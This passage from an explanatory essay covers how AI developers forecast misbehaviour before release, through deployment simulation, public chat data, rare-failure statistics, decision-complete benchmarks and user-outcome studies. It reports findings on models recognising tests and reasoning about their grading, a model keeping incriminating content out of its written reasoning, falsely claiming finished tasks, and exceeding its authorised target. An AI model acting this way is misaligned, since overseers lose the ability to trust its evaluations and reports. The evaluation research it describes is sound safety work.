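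### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own real conversations. On a logarithmic scale, the total error is then the sum of two parts:

$$\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}+\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

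The forecast and the rerun differ only in the source of the conversations, so any gap between them comes from that source. The rerun and the real rate involve the same model and conversations, so any gap between them comes from the simulation. If the forecast is 10, the rerun rate is 20 and the real rate is 40, each gap is a factor of two. If the real rate is 10 instead, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct despite both.

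Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they have since fixed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 was rerun on its own conversations. This figure leaves out the effect of changed conversations. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared simulations of the two models so that errors common to both would cancel out. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then.

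That effect was small in the study, perhaps because consecutive GPT-5 models are similar and people use them for similar things. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work if a model's capabilities suddenly expand. Even while the same model was in use, rates often changed more from week to week than they typically did between consecutive releases, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks complicate the comparison. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

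Agents make both problems harder. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tool results for about 120,000 of its employees' Codex sessions. At first, a third model used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones identified the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

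### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use *WildChat*, a dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates of behaviours were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close choice.

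Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. They also ranked the models within each category, so that differences between common and rare behaviours couldn't inflate the result, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, which is fair given that the conversations were two to three years old, but the range containing 95% of the predictions runs from about 11 times too low to about 11 times too high.

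The errors were far larger, by a factor of about 37, in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little of that work. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which some graders rely on. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding this reasoning raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

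### When the model recognises a test

Real conversations also help because the items in an ordinary suite can look like tests. If a model behaves better on inputs that look like tests, a suite made up entirely of such inputs covers only the part of real use that also looks like a test.

Williams and colleagues measured how large that part is for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also used a monitoring model to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee GPT-5.2.

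| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The traditional suites represent about 5% of real use when measured by this feature. This matters only if recognising a test affects the model, which the first column alone can't show. GPT-5.2 can identify an AIME question as a test when asked, but it rarely reasons about grading while solving one. In the scheming tests, however, the monitor rated metagaming's effect on the model's decisions at 50.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 0.05 in the simulation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation,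 and oversight*, also report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

The simulation's rates are close to the real ones, although similar totals could still come from different conversations. According to a reply in the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explicit mentions are rarer in the simulation than in real use because these suspicions tend to be set off by tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it. If so, the lower rate reflects a small defect in the simulation, which leaves out some of the errors and surprises that occur in real use.

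Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing down its suspicions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low rate of explicit mentions will therefore be weaker evidence that a newer model is not suspicious.

### No failures in n trials

Even a perfectly realistic simulation has a limited sample. Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent conversations. The chance of not seeing it at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is down to 5%:

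$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$, so $p\approx3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives both earlier figures, the 0.6% bound for 500 draws and the 30,000 draws needed for a rate of 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the bound is 0.003%.

The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The rule also assumes that trials are independent. If the 100,000 conversations come in related groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective sample size is about 36,000 and the bound rises to roughly 0.008%. Finally, the rule applies to a single behaviour chosen in advance. To be 95% sure that 20 behaviours with no sightings are all below the bound, an evaluator can allow each only a 0.25% chance of error, and since $\ln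 0.0025\approx-6$, the bound is again $6/n$. No formula of this kind accounts for conversations unlike those in the sample.

A low failure rate may still mean many failures. Zero failures in a million test conversations is consistent with a true rate of 3 in a million, which would produce about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Whether that number is tolerable depends on the kind of failure.

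OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and ruling it out would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Counting failures ignores how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may both get a safe reply, although one would produce a harmful reply once in ten attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

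For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. They can do this by sampling many replies, or more cheaply by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. It is roughly what to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. The method assumes that, for large $n$,

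$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Taking logarithms again shows that $\ln(-\ln Q)$ falls in a straight line as $\ln n$ rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to larger $n$. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples follow one of a few standard patterns under fairly general conditions.

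Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $Q$ of 0.03%, so $-\ln Q$ is about 8, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%, so $-\ln Q$ is about 4. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves $-\ln Q$. The forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is then $e^{-2}$, or 14%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably not have elicited the behaviour.

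Jones and colleagues tested the method with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key word, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

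Overall risk can be high even when every prompt is individually fairly safe. If prompt $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 100,000 prompts at 1 in 100,000 each, this comes to 63%.

The fit uses only ten data points, so it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test, and the worst behaviour may follow a different pattern that has not yet appeared in the sample. Like the rule of three, the method also requires the test prompts and the later ones to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of prompts, up to about a thousandfold, and acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Unlike the rule of three, the extrapolation also assumes a shape for the tail, which lets it forecast for far larger numbers of prompts.

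### Why stress tests remain necessary

OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. A random sample of ordinary conversations contains few determined attackers and almost no opportunities for catastrophe. It may also contain no conversations that use an ability earlier models lacked. To support a claim about worst-case behaviour, testers have to search for those situations deliberately.

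Such a search doesn't estimate how often a failure occurs in use. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the hard prompts about hate, but the graders flagged only 0.038% of its replies in real use for hate. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones because it didn't cover the prompts that cause them.

The two approaches can make the same model look quite different. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The results are compatible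 because the simulation tracks a wider range of behaviour, but the 0% alone would suggest a much more complete solution. OpenAI later added a note to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Ordinary conversations might still predict how models behave under stress. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misalignment in models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 models, the ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Everyday failures may reflect the same tendencies as serious ones, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday failures, such as poor judgement about when to refuse. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking would predict rare, serious failures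 well.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, as with the deadlines in the earlier example. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations overall, but only within a particular 0.1% of them, where its rate is 1 in 10,000. If evaluators can identify that 0.1%, they need only 30,000 conversations from it for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 30 million drawn at random from all conversations.

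## Whether the evidence is enough for a decision

Under the last candidate definition, a suite has coverage if its results are enough to make a particular decision correctly. Forecasts of how often a model misbehaves are useful mainly for deciding what to do with the model. A shop that accepts any failure rate below 5% doesn't need to know whether the rate is 1% or 2%, but it does need to know anything else that would change its decision.

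### Equal scores, different actions

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact criterion for whether test results are enough for a decision. A benchmark is complete for a decision when all systems with the same results require the same action. The paper calls a group of systems with the same results a fiber. A fiber is mixed if its members require different actions, in which case the results aren't enough to choose the right action for each.

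Suppose the shop will release an assistant only if it handles at least 80% of messages correctly and grants no more than 1% of the refund requests that company policy forbids. The shop's suite measures only the share of messages handled correctly.

| Assistant | Suite score | Forbidden refunds granted (not in the suite) | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | Release |
| B | 90% | 8% | Reject |
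| C | 70% | 0% | Reject |
| D | 70% | 8% | Reject |

A and B have the same score, but the shop should release only A, so they form a mixed fiber. C and D also share a score, and the shop should reject both. The score is therefore enough to decide on C and D, but not on A and B. If the shop also measures how often each assistant grants forbidden refunds, it can tell A from B and use the two results together to decide on all four assistants.

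In symbols, let $E(s)$ be the test results of system $s$ and $D(s)$ the right action. The benchmark is complete if some rule $\phi$ gives $D(s)=\phi(E(s))$ for every system. If it isn't complete, the share of systems whose results do settle the decision is

$$\text{Cert}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_z |C_z|\,\mathbf 1\{D\text{ is constant on }C_z\},$$

where $N$ is the number of systems and $C_z$ is the fiber of systems with results $z$.

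Further analysis of the score can't distinguish A from B, because any rank or confidence interval calculated from it will be the same for both. But if the suite already contains some forbidden refund requests, it may be enough to report the results on those requests separately, as Yadav recommends for parts of a suite.

A good correlation can also be a poor basis for a decision. Developers sometimes have a model write several answers and ask a second model, the judge, to pick the best one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge's correlation was 0.82 when the answers included clearly unhelpful ones, but 0.47 when they were all of similar quality. With similar answers, picking the best of four by the judge's score recovered only 21% of the possible gain. The paper recommends testing judges on similar answers because that is what they have to choose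 between in deployment.

### Perfect results on the wrong quantity

In the main simulation in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai represented each candidate as a list of eight hidden numbers. The benchmark measured some combinations of these numbers, while the decision depended on a different combination that only partly overlapped with them. They used conformal prediction, a standard way of attaching intervals to predictions, to construct 95% intervals from the benchmark data. The intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the measured response, but only 10.07% of the time for the unmeasured response that the decision depended on.

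They then widened the intervals to allow for what the benchmark doesn't measure. If $\hat y$ is the prediction and $Y$ the true value,

$$|Y-\hat y|\le\delta+R\,g.$$

Here $\delta$ is the error in predicting the measured responses, $g$ is the size of the part of the deployment response that the benchmark doesn't measure, and $R$ is how far a candidate can vary in that direction. With the extra term, the intervals contained the true value 94.91% of the time.

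The extra term, $Rg$, remains even when the benchmark error $\delta$ is zero. Suppose the prediction is 60, the shop requires 50, and $Rg$ is 15. The true value could then be anywhere from 45 to 75, so the shop can't tell whether the candidate meets its requirement. In the simulation with zero benchmark error, the results were enough to decide on 100% of candidates at $g=0$, 69.9% at $g=0.5$, and 45.4% at $g=1$, the hardest setting.

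Low benchmark error was also a poor basis for choosing a prediction model. The model with the lowest error could settle the decision for only 6% of its own top 100 candidates. Another model had a larger error but could settle it for all 100, because it captured the part of the response that mattered for the decision.

These percentages depend on the simulated space, so they don't estimate how often real benchmarks fail. The researchers could calculate $g$ because they had built the space, but for a language model, nobody knows what the hidden numbers are or how many there are.

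### Compounds, crystals and digit images

Mansouri and Arai also examined five real datasets, none involving language models. The table shows how often the recorded results were not enough to make a decision.

| Data | Recorded results | Decision depends on | Undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 (chemical compounds) | Seven toxicity tests | An eighth toxicity test | 97.9% |
| Materials for quantum devices | Performance of the material alone | Performance on a supporting layer | 23.0% |
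| Handwritten digits | A classifier's answer and confidence on a clean image | Whether it is also right on four distorted versions | 22.7% |
| Matbench Discovery (crystals) | Predicted formation energy | Whether the crystal is stable | 100% |
| JARVIS (materials) | Predicted formation energy | Whether an electronic property, the band gap, exceeds a threshold | 100% |

The last three figures are medians over several models. They look alarming partly because the criterion is so strict that one exception among thousands of cases makes a fiber mixed, and the median fiber in the Matbench analysis had 12,848 members. Comparing each crystal with its ten nearest neighbours instead raised the share of settled cases from 0 to 25.4%. As with content coverage, the answer depends on how finely one divides the cases. In Tox21, following the majority in each fiber gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of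 compounds.

In the main Matbench analysis, decisions based on predicted formation energy were, at best, no more accurate than giving every crystal the more common label. Even a user who tolerates some errors would have gained no accuracy from those predictions alone.

The researchers' remedy is to decide immediately only where past cases in the same fiber all agree, and to measure the missing quantity everywhere else. For Tox21, they also required at least 50 past cases. The share of wrong decisions fell from 1.19% to 0.027% in Tox21, and from 20.3% under the majority rule to 0.128% in JARVIS. Nearly all of this improvement came from the added measurements, because the procedure sent more than 99% of the Tox21 compounds and more than 97% of the JARVIS materials for measurement, which by construction gave the right answer.

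Of the few decisions made immediately, about 4% were wrong for Tox21 and 5% for JARVIS. The Tox21 error rate is higher than the 1.19% from following the majority everywhere, although it is based on only about 15 compounds per run. Fifty past cases without an exception are weak protection, since the true exception rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

Choosing the right extra measurement matters more than making many. In a test on 187 JARVIS materials, one added measurement settled 72.0% of cases, with wrong decisions on 0.54% of all materials. An alternative that resembled the existing benchmark settled 15.1%, with wrong decisions on 3.69%. The choice was easy in this test because the better measurement was another calculation of the band gap and had a correlation of 0.98 with the quantity the decision depended on, while the alternative was synthetic.

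### What people achieve with a model

Many decisions about AI depend on what happens to the people who use it. A health service that is considering a chatbot needs to know its effect, meaning the difference between patients' outcomes with and without it:

$$\Delta=\bar Y_{\text{with}}-\bar Y_{\text{without}}.$$

A test of the model alone measures neither term. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. The study used ten written scenarios about everyday medical situations. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

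| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. Based on this study, a health service that wanted to improve either result should not have introduced the chatbots, even though the models scored 94.9%.

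The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their answer. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone, at 90.8%, but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with participants. However, the margins of error overlap.

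Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, so longer lists were more likely to count. In conversation, the models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, while participants listed 1.33.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did across the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

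Simulated users were little better at predicting how well people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and compared its success with people's on each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that people also did ten points better on scenarios where the simulated patient did ten points better. The slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the level of care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

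The margins of error are wide because there are only ten scenarios per model, so a modest relation is still possible. The simulated patients' results for the level of care were nearly always 0% or 100%, which would push the slope below 1 even if they ranked the scenarios correctly. They are still poor forecasts, because people's results varied much more gradually.

Other comparisons show why simulated users can mislead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation overestimated agents' success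 on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the error.

In some settings, a model's own results better predict the results of people using it. *ChatBench* (2025) compared models' accuracy on benchmark questions with the accuracy of people who used the models to answer them. When the models answered in free text, the two accuracies differed by 10 percentage points on average. Predictions for single questions were weaker, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 even after the researchers included how well people did unaided. Perhaps people get more of a model's knowledge when they have a ready-made question to pass on. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticizes medical benchmarks for skipping the earlier stage, when a patient has to explain the problem.

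Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the study can't show how well people would do with current models. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The participants also imagined their symptoms, without the worry or physical sensations that real patients have.

### Pupils' learning as the outcome

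Education has a similar problem, but the outcome takes much longer to appear. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of US fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with those of trained human observers and with each teacher's "value added", how much more the teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

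Kendall's $\tau$ measured how consistently the models put pairs of lessons in the same order as the other measures did. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the experts' ratings. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree correspondingly more with pupils' learning, and in many cases the relation to learning was negative.

Combining models made this worse. On how well teachers dealt with pupils' mistakes, the median $\tau$ between ratings and learning was about −0.15 for individual models. It fell to about −0.28 for groups that gave more weight to models with more knowledge of teaching. If no lessons were tied, that would mean 64% of pairs of lessons were in the wrong order. Using only the lessons that several models rated the same didn't help either, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

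Hardy and Kim also used generalizability theory to test whether a better model or prompt would solve the problem. They report that these choices reliably account for only 15% of the variation in the error. Much of the rest came from interactions with particular transcripts. A new prompt might therefore improve the rating of one lesson but is unlikely to help consistently.

However, the outcome measure is very noisy. In preliminary checks, the human experts' $\tau$ with value added ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. Their $\tau$ for dealing with mistakes was only 0.02 and failed two of seven robustness tests. A rating covers a short part of one lesson, whereas value added reflects a whole year of teaching. The models' negative results are hard to dismiss, but it isn't clear how well any rater could do from a transcript.

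The study supports the conclusion that a school shouldn't use these models' ratings to decide which teaching works best merely because they sound expert or resemble experts' ratings. It didn't measure the effect of AI on children, since none of the pupils learned from the models.

### When to stop measuring

Under Mansouri and Arai's definition, a suite is complete only for a particular decision. The shop can reject C and D on their scores alone, but a second shop that needs only 60% of messages handled correctly could not. A suite's publisher can't know every user's requirements. Mansouri and Arai accept this and want reports to name the action a score is meant to support, the share of cases it leaves undecided and what it would take to decide the rest. I don't think this is much of a weakness in their definition, because every definition of coverage needs a named target.

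A more serious problem is that nobody knows the full set of possible systems. One pair like A and B proves that a suite is incomplete, but proving completeness requires a claim about every system the suite might be used to evaluate, including future ones. More detailed results can even make an incomplete suite look complete. With 500 pass-or-fail items there are $2^{500}$ possible patterns of results, so each model tested so far will probably have a fiber to itself. None of those fibers is mixed, but only because each contains a single tested model.

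One reply is to narrow the set with assumptions. In another simulation, the benchmark results alone were enough to decide 16.1% of cases. Adding a known relation between the benchmark and the hidden quantity raised this to 97.0%, with no wrong decisions. But the researchers knew the relation because they had built it into the simulation. The shop might assume that no assistant with a high score grants forbidden refunds, but B would be a counterexample.

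A more practical reply is to decide separately for each kind of message. There will never be 50 assistants with identical results, but there may be thousands of similar messages. The shop can let an assistant answer the kinds of message where it has a long, clean record and send the others to staff. The record still has to come from the same assistant, and an update to the assistant may make the record out of date.

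Outcome data also arrive late. Value added takes a school year to measure, and the medical study appeared in February 2026, more than a year after its data collection ended. But collecting the data took less than eight weeks, and participants received £2.25 each, so a developer could run such a trial before a wide release. For slower outcomes, it can release a system to a few users first and expand as results come in. Hardy and Kim argue that when outcomes are noisy and delayed, researchers should design better studies and report uncertainty honestly rather than stop measuring outcomes.

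Evaluators don't have to remove all uncertainty, only the part that could change the decision. In the earlier example, the shop's suite left out late deliveries and refunds, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2%. Suppose the shop will accept up to 20%. It tests late deliveries, which are a quarter of all messages, and finds a failure rate of 4%. This adds one percentage point, and refunds can add at most 15 more, so the overall rate must be between 2.2% and 17.2%. The shop can release the assistant without testing refunds. If its limit were 10%, it would have to continue. (This ignores sampling error, and a shop that cares about forbidden refunds in particular would have to test them in any case.)

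When the shop can't be certain, it can compare the cost of another test with the losses the test would prevent. Suppose a wrong release would cost £10,000 and there is a 5% chance that the current decision is wrong. The expected loss is £500. A £200 test that reduces the chance to 1% saves £400 on average, so it is worth running. After that, even a perfect test could save only £100 on average, so another £200 test would not be worth running.

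Mansouri and Arai made the same calculation for their data. Measuring every undecided case was worthwhile in JARVIS if a measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision, but in Tox21 only if it cost less than 1.18% as much. Above that threshold, a Tox21 user would do better to follow the majority, even though the results are incomplete for 97.9% of the compounds.
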